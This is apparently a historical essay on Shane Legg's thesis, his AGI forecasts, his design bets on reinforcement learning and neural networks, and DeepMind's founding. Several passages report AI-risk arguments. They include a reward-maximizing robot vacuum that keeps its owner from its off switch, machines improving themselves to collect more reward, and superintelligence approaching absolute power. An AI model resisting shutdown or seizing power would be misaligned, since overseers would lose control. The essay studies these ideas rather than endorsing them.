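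A predictor that is complicated by the theorem's standard can still be small compared with a neural network. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, while a network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up two gigabytes. The theorem is therefore a much greater obstacle to writing a powerful predictor as a page of equations than to training a network with a billion weights. No network learns every sequence up to some high complexity, but a network can be useful without doing so.

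### What mathematics can't certify

Legg's other main result, Theorem 5.6.1, concerns whether a program can be proved to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Legg showed that, for any such set of axioms, once n is large enough, no program that learns all these sequences can be proved to do so.

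His argument adapts one by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It uses a program that searches through all possible proofs in order, stops when it finds a proof that some predictor learns all sequences of up to a million bits, and prints that predictor. The program can be short because it contains only the axioms, instructions for listing proofs, and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 30 bits to write down. Any predictor it prints can't be much more complex than the program, because the program is one way of describing that predictor. But by Theorem 5.3.3, a predictor with this property needs about a million bits. The search therefore never succeeds, so no such proof exists.

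The limit depends on the axioms and the reference machine. For reasonable choices of both, Legg put it on the order of 1,000 bits, which is small enough that it could matter.

Legg concluded that work on very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. He extended this conclusion to reinforcement learning, because a reinforcement learner has to predict future rewards. This gave him a mathematical reason to build and test systems, but not to prefer neural networks to other testable approaches.

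The theorem applies only to proofs that a program can learn everything up to some level. A program could have that ability without anyone being able to prove it. The theorem also doesn't cover every property that matters for safety, so someone might be able to prove that a program never sends a certain command even if nobody could prove how much the program can learn.

### What is left of the plan to scale AIXI down

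The sequences behind these results are extremely slow to compute. Legg's Lemma 5.5.2 shows that one short, fixed predictor can learn any sequence whose nth bit some program writes within 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of n bits or fewer for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It discards those whose output doesn't match the bits seen, then uses the first remaining program, in a fixed order, to predict the next bit. Eventually it settles on a program that produces the right sequence.

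A limit of 2ⁿ steps allows about 10³⁰ steps for the hundredth bit, which would have taken the fastest computer of 2008 some 40 million years. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn take even longer to compute, so nobody will come across one in practice.

But the lemma doesn't provide a usable method, because by the hundredth bit its predictor would be running about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. It also doesn't establish what a fast predictor can learn or how much data it needs. Legg saw that limiting only the running time of the sequences makes the problem trivial, because this slow predictor solves it. Limiting the predictor as well would be more realistic, but the mathematics becomes much harder. He described the goal as efficient prediction of sequences with "certain computational resource bounds", and admitted that even the right way to define these sequences was an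 open problem.

AIXI also has to plan, and the number of possible futures it must consider grows exponentially with the number of cycles it looks ahead. Hutter and Jan Poland had made a version that learned to play simple repeated games and looked eight cycles ahead. Each player had two moves, so there were 4⁸, or 65,536, possible futures. With ten moves each, there would be 10¹⁶. Hutter's more general version, AIXItl, was computable in principle but needed impossibly large resources.

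Legg's own attempt to scale AIXI down produced a new rule for temporal-difference learning, which was a useful improvement to reinforcement learning but didn't bring anyone noticeably closer to AIXI. He found the rule in a collection of Hutter's handwritten derivations. The standard method has a learning rate, a number that determines how far each correction moves an estimate, and researchers usually set it by trial and error. The new rule calculates a rate for each change from one state to another. In Legg's tests it did better than the standard method in every setting, including a small grid world with wind, where the agent had to choose actions. The advantage over one well-known algorithm, Q(λ), was fairly small, and the main benefit was not having to tune the rate by hand.

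### Three routes to an intelligent machine

In chapter 7 Legg turned from theorems to speculation. He called the chapter's subject almost taboo among researchers, who had been embarrassed by the failed predictions of the 1960s. He argued that nobody could rule out intelligent machines, and that even a small probability of them deserved attention because the consequences would be so large. He didn't try to show that they would arrive, or when.

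Legg's case that machines could surpass people relies mostly on hardware. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much power. The fibers that connect neurons carry signals at up to 75 meters per second. By Legg's figures, the wires on a chip carried them at 300 million meters per second and were about 20 times thinner. Machines could also copy knowledge from one another instead of having to learn it. Legg acknowledged that none of this shows how to program such a machine, but it does make it hard to believe that the brain is the best possible design. He still rejects that idea. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he answered "absolutely not" when asked whether human intelligence is the upper limit.

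Researchers could try to build an intelligent machine by starting from theory, either scaling AIXI down or improving some other technique. Legg thought a breakthrough might well come instead from somebody discovering an algorithm that predicts many kinds of sequences efficiently, after which theorists could work out which sequences it handles and why. He named Bayesian networks, prediction with expert advice, artificial neural networks and reasoning engines as methods that might suddenly advance, along with "any one of a dozen other techniques", but he didn't try to estimate the chances of such an advance.

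Legg also considered simulating the brain. He argued that this wouldn't require fully understanding how the brain works, as long as the simulation faithfully reproduced its neurons and their connections. He concentrated on the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles perception, language and planning. Its structure is much the same throughout, which suggested to him that a single learning mechanism does many different jobs. He cited an experiment on newborn ferrets in which scientists rerouted nerves to swap the inputs to the visual and auditory cortex, and each region learned to process its new input.

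Legg thought the necessary computing power might not be far off. A human cortex has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and neurons fire up to about 100 times a second, which gives about 10¹⁶ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 could do 10¹⁵. If the estimate was a hundred times too low, he expected a wait of about ten years. An IBM group had already simulated a network the size of a mouse's cortex at a seventh of real speed. But the estimate treats a synapse's work as a single operation, and Legg noted that many molecular neuroscientists believed the true requirement was much higher.

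The remaining route was artificial evolution. A computer would create many candidate agents, test them, and make altered copies of the best ones. Natural evolution took billions of years, but most of that time went into producing multicellular life, and it never selected for intelligence alone. Legg suggested using the universal intelligence measure to select for intelligence alone. Agents would start with trivial problems and get harder ones as they improved, while still having to solve the easy ones. This would give the theory a practical use, though he didn't know how well it would work. Evolving populations tend to fill up with close relatives of the current best agent and then stop improving. He and Hutter had worked on methods that avoid this by preserving agents at many levels of performance.

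Neural networks have a place in all three routes, as one of the techniques that might advance, as what a brain simulation would copy, and as a possible form for evolving agents. Legg pointed out that networks of neurons were the only representation in which intelligence was known to have evolved, but added that something closer to an ordinary programming language might be more efficient on a computer. So in June 2008 he took neural networks seriously but hadn't yet committed to them. He sounded more committed in *Interview with Shane Legg*, a later, undated interview with Jonathan Despres. There he called recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, "an area ripe for a revolution" and said he hoped to be part of it.

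### The argument for concern

In the last section of the thesis, Legg considers whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. One of his premises is that humans dominate life on earth because of their intelligence, not their size, strength or speed. He reasons that anything much more intelligent than people would have enormous power, with consequences that are difficult to imagine. This reasoning doesn't depend on rewards or goals, so it would apply to any very capable machine, including one that only answered questions for its owner.

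Legg was certain that once someone had demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, a much larger and more powerful one would follow shortly. This is a prediction about how companies and governments would act, and it depends on the machine being useful and hardware being available, and again not on the machine's objective.

Legg then turned to an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all such activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. It requires great ability and a reason to keep improving the machines. Human engineers could keep asking for improvements, or a reward maximizer might make them without being asked if it predicted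 that a more capable successor would collect more reward. The argument therefore doesn't depend on reward maximization, though reward maximization makes it easier to imagine an explosion happening without human help.

Legg didn't address a gap in Good's argument. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so the process could slow down instead of exploding. Chapter 5 of his thesis is relevant here, although he didn't make the connection. A program working without new information can't produce another program much more complex than itself, and Theorem 5.3.3 links a predictor's generality to its complexity. A machine cut off from the world could therefore make its successors only slightly more general in that sense. It could still make them much faster, and a machine with an internet connection would have plenty of new information.

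Legg ended his argument by claiming that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, because "by definition" it could achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. His case for concern uses the universal intelligence measure only here, and the measure implies that the machine could do a great deal, not that it would do harm. Legg denied that power is good or evil in itself and wrote that it "amplifies intention". He thought the result could be a nightmare or an age of unprecedented prosperity, depending partly on how well people prepared. He wanted them to start preparing before the machines looked imminent, since societies had taken centuries to debate principles as basic as racial equality.

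Legg didn't specify whose intention the machine would amplify. If it is the owner's, the danger is that bad or careless people will use the machine. If the machine has goals of its own, it could be dangerous even when everyone involved means well. There is reason to expect this second danger from a utility maximizer, as with the robot vacuum cleaner that keeps its owner away from the switch. Legg had the mathematics to make this argument about AIXI, but he didn't make it in this section, where the word "reward" never appears.

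That makes Legg a less straightforward counterexample to the framing claim. He modeled a superintelligent machine as a reward maximizer, but in the thesis his belief that such machines might be disastrous doesn't depend on that model. Someone worried about sheer ability has an obvious reason to follow whichever technology is producing it, and may have more reason to do so than someone who thinks the danger comes from a fixed ranking of outcomes.

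Legg described SIAI as perhaps the leading organization for the safe development of powerful AI. Its 2007 conference had attracted speakers such as Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which he took as a sign that the subject was becoming respectable. He introduced Yudkowsky as SIAI's main researcher and noted that none of his several documents on safety and Friendly AI had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. SIAI followed work on AIXI and had put one of Hutter's papers on its list of core readings. Nick Hay, a doctoral student with ties to SIAI, was looking into whether the theory could be used to study the safety of intelligent machines. Legg hoped his own introduction to AIXI would bring more people into this kind of research.

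He told Despres that he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety but wasn't expecting much, because the problem was so tricky. In an October 2009 talk, he predicted there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s, according to *Halloween nightmare scenario early 2020s* (2009).

### Where the concern came from

In later interviews, Legg has been more precise about when he started to expect AGI than about when he started to fear it. He told TIME in 2023 that more than two decades earlier he had forecast a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. At the time, he was a software engineer and had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he started his doctorate at IDSIA.

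He explained his reasoning in an October 2023 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Around 2001, Kurzweil's book had convinced him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. That would make algorithms that could use them increasingly valuable, so people would probably find such algorithms. He calculated that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a human experiences in a lifetime, and he expected big things to happen around then. This reasoning doesn't involve AIXI. The forecast came before his work with Hutter and was one of his reasons for doing it, although he had already written his master's thesis on Solomonoff induction.

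It is harder to establish when Legg began to worry. He told Patel that he had been worried about AGI safety "well before DeepMind". The thesis confirms this, but the phrase could mean any time before 2010. He added that he had known Dario Amodei since about 2005 and that the two had talked about safety on and off. TIME wrote that this kind of thinking had preoccupied him for more than two decades, but that may not refer to the danger, because the article goes straight on to his timeline. These are also recollections from 15 or 20 years later. The forecast has better support, because Patel could quote a 2011 blog post in which Legg left it unchanged "once again".

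When Patel asked about the thesis, Legg said the theory had clarified for him what intelligence is. He also thought AIXI had shown that a sufficiently good sequence predictor needs only search and a reward signal to become a general agent. He still regarded the choice of reference machine as unresolved, and had come to prefer human intelligence in a human-like environment as the standard. He didn't mention AIXI when he talked about his worries.

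Legg's concern about superintelligent machines most likely came from sources other than Hutter's theory, which gave him an exact description of such a machine. Kurzweil's trends gave Legg a reason to think that these machines might arrive in his lifetime, and the thesis cites Kurzweil for its estimate of the brain's computing power. The idea of an intelligence explosion came from Good. Hutter's theory may well have strengthened the concern, since it is easier to take a machine seriously when one can prove theorems about it. Legg wrote that one goal of the thesis was to promote superintelligent machines as a topic for scientific study, "even if just theoretically for now".

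## Why did Legg bet on neural networks and reinforcement learning?

In June 2008 Legg thought that neural networks might suddenly advance, but so might a dozen other techniques. He then joined the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London, where his supervisor was Peter Dayan, who had helped work out how the brain learns from reward. By the end of 2009 Legg had a fairly specific design in mind, and he explained his reasoning in the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), a yearly review of his predictions. He thought that computers would soon be fast enough for AGI and that neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. They didn't understand the cortex, but he expected machine learning to produce something that could take its place.

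### Computing power

Legg had plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years, using scores on LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a large system of equations. He expected the exponential growth to continue, reaching about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. In his thesis, he had estimated that a human cortex needed roughly 10¹⁶, and a supercomputer twice that fast was due in little more than a year. Desktop machines were also improving, and a PC with two good graphics cards could do about 10¹³ operations per second. Legg had read a paper in which such cards trained large deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors.

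Legg concluded that hardware probably wouldn't hold AGI back any longer, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would help with that too, because researchers could search more widely and succeed with less efficient methods.

One reader objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, so computer hardware must be on the wrong path. Legg replied that a processor's power use rises with the square of its frequency. By that rule, a processor running at a tenth of the speed needs a hundredth of the power. A hundred of them use as much power as the fast one and do ten times the work, provided the problem splits into many small parts. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs through billions of cycles. Legg therefore saw graphics cards, which have many slower cores, as a step toward the brain's way of computing.

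His prediction for 2020 was about two years early. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest machine that year, reached 0.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on LINPACK, and the American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. A LINPACK result of 10²⁰ before 2030 looks unlikely, since El Capitan, which ranked first in late 2024, reached about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. But LINPACK requires 64-bit arithmetic, and neural networks can use much less precise numbers. One of Nvidia's H100 chips does about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster of 100,000 has a theoretical peak of 10²⁰. Companies had clusters of that size by the end of 2024, so the hardware for Legg's purpose arrived years before 2030.

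### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

In temporal-difference learning, the agent keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from each situation onward. When it moves from one situation to the next, it calculates a prediction error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received on the way, and γ is the discount on later reward. The agent then multiplies δ by the learning rate and adds the result to V(now).

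Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner's estimated value is 2 for the corridor and 10 for the kitchen, with no discount and a learning rate of 0.1. It rolls from the corridor into the kitchen without picking up any dust, so it earns no points. The error is 0 + 10 − 2 = 8, so the corridor's value rises by 0.8 to 2.8. The vacuum cleaner has learned something about the corridor before earning any points, because the corridor led to a room that already had a high estimated value.

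In experiments that became famous in the 1990s, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys. Typically, a light came on and juice followed shortly afterward. The table gives the errors that temporal-difference learning predicts if the juice is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the expected reward just before it stays close to 0.

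| Trial | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 |
| After many trials, but without the juice | 1 | −1 |

The neurons behaved much like these numbers. At first they fired in a burst when the juice came. After training they fired at the light instead of the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine carries the prediction error of temporal-difference learning, a method computer scientists had developed for machines.

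In *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan called these theories compelling for a range of data but an incomplete picture of how the brain controls action. Psychologists had long believed that at least two systems were at work, partly because of how rats behave when they learn to press a lever for food and then eat their fill. Rats with little training press less right away, as if they had worked out that the lever only leads to food they don't want, while rats with a lot of training keep pressing, as if they had stored a high value for the lever and hadn't updated it. Reinforcement learning has both kinds of method. A model-free learner looks up stored values. A model-based learner, of which AIXI is an extreme example, predicts the consequences of its actions, which makes good use of limited experience but takes a lot of computation.

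Legg was impressed that the brain used both methods and switched between them. He listed other features that a designer might want in a reinforcement learner, such as internal rewards for informative cues and ways to keep track of uncertainty. Leading experts told him they already had a pretty good idea of how reinforcement learning worked in the brain. There was evidence for three versions of temporal-difference learning, and he expected the matter to be settled within a year or so, but researchers were still arguing about the mechanism years later.

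A reader said he had found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI in a fair number of neuroscience papers. Legg answered that many people had told him over the years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He argued that the brain uses it for something important, so it can be an important part of a design that works. He thought such hints from the brain shrink the space of designs to search "exponentially". If each hint ruled out half the candidates, ten hints would leave about one in a thousand.

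This is a reasonable but limited argument for trying reinforcement learning. Rats have dopamine neurons too, so temporal-difference learning can't be what separates human intelligence from a rat's. Legg thought the real difficulty was in the cortex.

### A stand-in for the cortex

Legg called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack". Researchers would soon have much more detailed maps of its wiring, but he didn't find wiring all that enlightening, and researchers had little ability to watch the cortex at work. He suspected that neuroscientists studying it wouldn't be much use to AGI projects for at least five years. His thesis had considered simulating the brain neuron by neuron, but he now expected machine learning to succeed first, with models that would "essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI" within the next ten years.

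He named several candidates. Deep belief networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues had introduced in 2006, learn one layer at a time from unlabeled data. The lowest layer finds patterns in the raw data, and each higher layer finds patterns among those found by the layer below. Slow feature analysis looks for quantities that change slowly. The pixels from the vacuum cleaner's camera change with every turn, but the chair in the room is still there, so a slowly changing signal is more likely to be about something real. Liquid computation models feed their input into a large network with fixed random connections and train only the part that reads out the result. Legg liked echo state networks, a close relative, because they achieved a lot with a very simple design. He also mentioned temporal graphical models, which describe how the probable causes of what one observes change over time.

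Legg wanted a model that learned to represent the world at several levels of abstraction and could predict how it would change. He was open to different methods of building one, including slow feature analysis and graphical models, which don't have to use a neural network.

Legg's general bet turned out better than the specific methods he named. Deep belief networks went out of fashion within a few years, once researchers found they could train all the layers together. None of the others led directly to today's systems either. But a large language model has many layers, learns from mostly unlabeled data and predicts what comes next in a sequence, which is close to what he had described. The transformer, the type of network behind these models, dates from 2017, within his ten years.

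### What came from AIXI and what came from the brain

Legg's design resembles AIXI in outline. A learned model replaces Solomonoff induction, and reinforcement learning does much of the planning with an amount of computation that a real computer can handle. Someone who had spent years on AIXI would naturally look for a predictor and a planner in the brain, and Legg had already worked on temporal-difference learning for his thesis. Thinking about reward maximization probably helped him see sooner than most why dopamine mattered.

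But the theory gave him no reason to prefer a neural network to any other program that predicts well, and the 2009 post doesn't mention AIXI. With hindsight, in 2023, he did connect the two, telling Patel that what had happened was "actually very aligned" with his thesis because today's large models are extremely good sequence predictors.

Neuroscience supported Legg's bet on reinforcement learning much better than his bet on neural networks. The dopamine experiments were direct evidence that a working intelligence uses reinforcement learning, whereas the brain showed only that some network of neurons could do the cortex's job. Legg was confident that an artificial network would soon do it too, mainly because of progress in machine learning and faster hardware. He still saw the brain as a useful guide, and in a March 2010 talk he argued that the brain's architecture, as it was emerging from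 neuroscience, offered design insights for AGI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010).

Legg's picture of a dangerous AI didn't keep him away from learning systems, and it may even have drawn him toward them. But his version of the utility maximizer learned from a reward signal, as animals do. People who started from a more abstract version, which didn't need to learn at all, had less reason to be interested in dopamine's role in learning.

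### The forecast

In the 2009 post, Legg wrote that he had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. That dates the forecast to about 1999, slightly earlier than the date he later gave Patel. A year among neuroscientists had changed his view of how AGI would come, but it had hardly changed his forecast. The most likely year was still 2025, though the mean of his distribution was 2028 because the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the average. He put a 90% probability on the years from 2018 to 2036.

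Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to SIAI, objected in the comments that this range was too narrow. He argued that other people of similar ability who knew about AI and neuroscience disagreed with each other, and that Legg needed a good explanation for this. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, thought about AGI design and also took the growth of computing power seriously. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they were quite likely a biased sample.

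Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and cognitive science, as a counterexample because he disagreed very strongly with Legg's dates. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg wrote, adding that cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI. He said he did not know a lot about the field, and the few papers he had seen struck him as shaky and speculative, almost like philosophy.

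Shulman had the stronger argument in this exchange. Legg explained why he didn't share Tenenbaum's view, but his low opinion of a field he barely knew was a poor reason to be 90% sure.

He seems to have been less sure than the post implied. In a 2011 email interview, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. On the last day of that year, he left the mode and mean of his forecast unchanged and described it as log-normal, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. A log-normal curve with that mode and mean leaves less than a 1% chance for the years after 2050, compared with 10% in the interview. His central date was stable, but the uncertainty around it depended a lot on how he expressed it.

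He also predicted in that last post that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in 2022, about two and a half years late. It was a single network that could caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but it couldn't process sound.

The year 2025 ended without AGI by Legg's own standard. He now uses "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. To test for it, he proposes giving a system a large set of tasks with known human performance, then having a team spend a month or more looking for any ordinary cognitive task it still fails. In December 2025 he told Google DeepMind's podcast that "we're not there yet", citing weaknesses in learning new skills over time and in reasoning about images. He guessed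 it would take about two more years. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI, which would also match the most exceptional human achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI.

Legg brought his forecast forward on 25 November 2026, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Five days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Anthropic's Claude.

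In 2009 Legg predicted that skeptics would deny AGI when it arrived, but in September 2026 he himself said it was premature to claim that anyone had achieved it. His central date has held up well for a forecast he settled on in about 1999. Shulman's objection still stands, though, because AGI in 2028 would also be consistent with a range twice as wide.

### The Halloween Scenario

Two months before the post, on 31 October 2009, Legg presented much of the same reasoning to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. It was a meeting of UKH+, a group interested in using technology to improve human abilities. David Wood's account of the talk, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (2009), concentrates on the last slide.

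The slide described the early 2020s. Legg assumed that desktop computers capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second would be widely available, that researchers would have powerful algorithms similar to deep belief networks, and that they would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. Many groups would then be working on brain-like designs for AGI. Some would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops. In Wood's telling, the danger is that an algorithm almost at human level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent on the larger machine, with unpredictable results. Legg expected there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

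In the talk, Legg also presented MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that a computer can run. It had learned tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors, a simple version of Pac-Man, and mazes in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. Its developers were teaching it checkers and planned to try chess next. Nobody had programmed it with good strategies for any of these games. So in late 2009 Legg still saw promise in scaling down AIXI, as well as in brain-inspired methods, but two months later he left this approach off his list of candidates for the role of the cortex.

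Wood considered two responses to the scenario. Moving researchers from AGI to Friendly AI looked very hard to him, because they worked independently in many countries. Counting on AGI to take longer seemed reckless, given the progress Legg had described.

Much of this came true, but the sudden jump did not. By the early 2020s several well-funded groups were trying to build AGI with large neural networks and reinforcement learning, and nobody had a practical theory of Friendly AI. The hardware assumption was only roughly right. A desktop with two of Nvidia's best gaming cards of 2022 could do about a sixth of 10¹⁵ operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, and passed 10¹⁵ only in 8-bit arithmetic. More importantly, the leading laboratories trained their main models on large clusters and kept adding computing power from one generation to the next, rather than perfecting an algorithm on desktops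 and then moving it to a supercomputer. This gave them some warning of what a larger model might do.

### The 2011 interview

The 2011 interview was one of a series in which the interviewer emailed AI experts about risk. Legg said the chance of human extinction from badly designed AI depended on the time frame. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

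Legg also addressed the gap his thesis had left in the argument for an intelligence explosion. He suspected that the people who understood a human-level system would scale it well beyond human level, and that it would be likely to improve itself only after that. He wrote that "we just don't know" whether this self-improvement would be very fast or impossible. It might be impossible because even an ideal algorithm could gain less and less intelligence from each addition of computing power.

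Legg wanted much more money for work on the risks but thought the larger obstacle was cultural, because few researchers expected human-level AI in their lifetimes. He also thought too much attention could be dangerous, because an arms race might follow if governments and large companies began to panic in secret. He suggested that one sign of human-level AI getting close would be a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from what it perceived, and apply what it learned in one game to another.

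The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to solve AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was, let alone how a human-level AI would work, so it was hard to see how they could make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but he expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI.

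One reader objected that understanding AGI isn't the same as building it, and that researchers could study a whole class of designs and explore within it only after verifying that the class was safe. That order would be better if it were possible, but Legg had already concluded in his thesis that research on very general systems would have to become largely experimental. Such research needs a system to experiment on, and by 2011 his company was trying to build one.

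## How far did Legg's view of AGI risk shape DeepMind's founding?

In August 2009, fifteen months before DeepMind's founding, Legg published a plan for making AGI safe that looked rather different from the company. In the blog post, *Funding safe AGI*, he wrote that SIAI seemed to him, as an outsider, to consider AGI so dangerous to build that only one centrally coordinated project, working toward a provably correct design, had any hope of a safe result. Legg thought that backing "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" would almost certainly fail.

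He proposed a parent organization that would work like a venture capital firm. It would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and take on new teams with new ideas. General ideas about AGI safety would develop in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, the priority would be to make its design as safe as possible.

Backing several teams raises the odds that at least one builds AGI. If each team has a 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent teams succeeds. SIAI, however, was mainly worried about what happens after a success. A venture capital firm can write off nine bad investments if the tenth does well, but one unsafe AGI could do damage that nine careful teams couldn't undo. The plan makes more sense if other people are going to build AGI anyway, as Legg expected. A provably safe design may then be useless if another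 team builds AGI first, whereas a backer of several leading teams has some influence over whoever does.

The plan also requires somebody to notice serious progress early enough, and the team to accept a delay while people work on safety. The parent organization could threaten to cut off the team's funding, but a team close to AGI would have little trouble finding another investor.

### One company instead of several teams

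DeepMind was a single company with its own research program, not a fund with stakes in rival teams. It did have a little of the competition that Legg wanted. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019) describes an internal leaderboard on which programs from different teams competed to master virtual environments, but those teams took much the same approach.

Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, preferred a single team, according to a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026), quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never one of the Singularity enthusiasts but shared their assumption that a "singleton", one project without serious rivals, offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined elite scientists working together at a secluded research center, somewhat like the Manhattan Project. On central coordination,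 then, he was closer to the plan Legg had attributed to SIAI than to Legg's own.

Hassabis also hoped for proofs, but only once AGI was close. In 2022 he told the company's podcast that the best thing might be to pause at that point, analyze the systems in minute detail and "maybe even prove things mathematically" about them. According to the excerpts in *DeepMind: The Podcast*, he had already told the mathematician Terence Tao that this would be more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis. SIAI wanted the proofs before anyone built the system, whereas Legg and Hassabis both expected to do the most important safety work on a design that already existed. In that respect, the 2009 plan resembles the company's approach.

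### How the founders met and found their first investor

Hassabis and Legg met at University College London, when AGI was an embarrassing subject for a researcher to bring up. Legg recalled on the podcast that people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away, and that some of them applied for jobs at DeepMind years later. Hassabis and Legg both took AGI seriously, which gave them a good reason to work together, whatever they thought about its dangers.

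Mallaby's account is the closest to Hassabis. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. *Book Review*, on the blog Millicosm, retells the story. Hassabis's university friend David Silver had worked himself to exhaustion at Elixir, Hassabis's failed video game company, and wasn't ready for another venture. Hassabis turned to Legg, who had already spent years among people interested in AGI. Suleyman, Hassabis's friend since their school days, completed the group.

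DeepMind first appeared in public in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, SIAI's yearly conference in the San Francisco area. The opening slide of Hassabis's talk, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", had the company's logo in the corner. He argued that researchers had been pursuing AGI in two wrong ways. Some had tried to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need, but he said the brain's workings were too subtle for that. Others were trying to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works.

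He wanted to imitate the brain's general methods of processing information. As an example, he cited evidence that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them. Legg had reached a similar position by late 2009. Hodson describes the talk in some detail but doesn't mention the danger of AGI.

Hodson reports that the talk was a pretext, and that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. In the Millicosm version, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Both accounts could be true, since Hassabis may have spent a year wanting an invitation that Legg's acquaintances could provide, but Legg gets much more credit in the second. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis refused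 to be interviewed, so Hodson may not have heard about the introductions. If Mallaby is right, Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get its first large investor a year after Legg had criticized the approach of Yudkowsky's institute.

DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Hodson dates the official founding to 15 November 2010, although the company's first accounts begin on 23 September. It had previously been called Friars 2022 Limited. The company moved into the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from the university.

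### What the investors wanted

Thiel, who provided 70% of the money in DeepMind's first round, wanted AGI sooner and was not investing to make it safer. At the 2009 Summit he had said that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who worries a great deal about AI risk, invested in DeepMind only after its first round (series A). People sometimes name him alongside Thiel as one of the original backers, a mistake Tallinn himself has corrected. His investment fund joined in series B and C and ended up with about 1% of the company, or about $6 million of the $600 million that Hodson says Google paid. Although Tallinn didn't get the company started, his investment is evidence that DeepMind attracted investors who were worried about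 AI.

Elon Musk also owned a small stake in DeepMind. In *The control key* (2023), Hassabis describes visiting Musk's rocket factory after the two had met at a conference in 2012. Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness in case of war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilization on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. This shows that Hassabis, and not only Legg, discussed the danger of AI with a future investor, though he was recalling the conversation 11 years later.

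### Three reasons to build AGI

Legg had the most developed view of the danger, as his thesis and the 2011 interview show.

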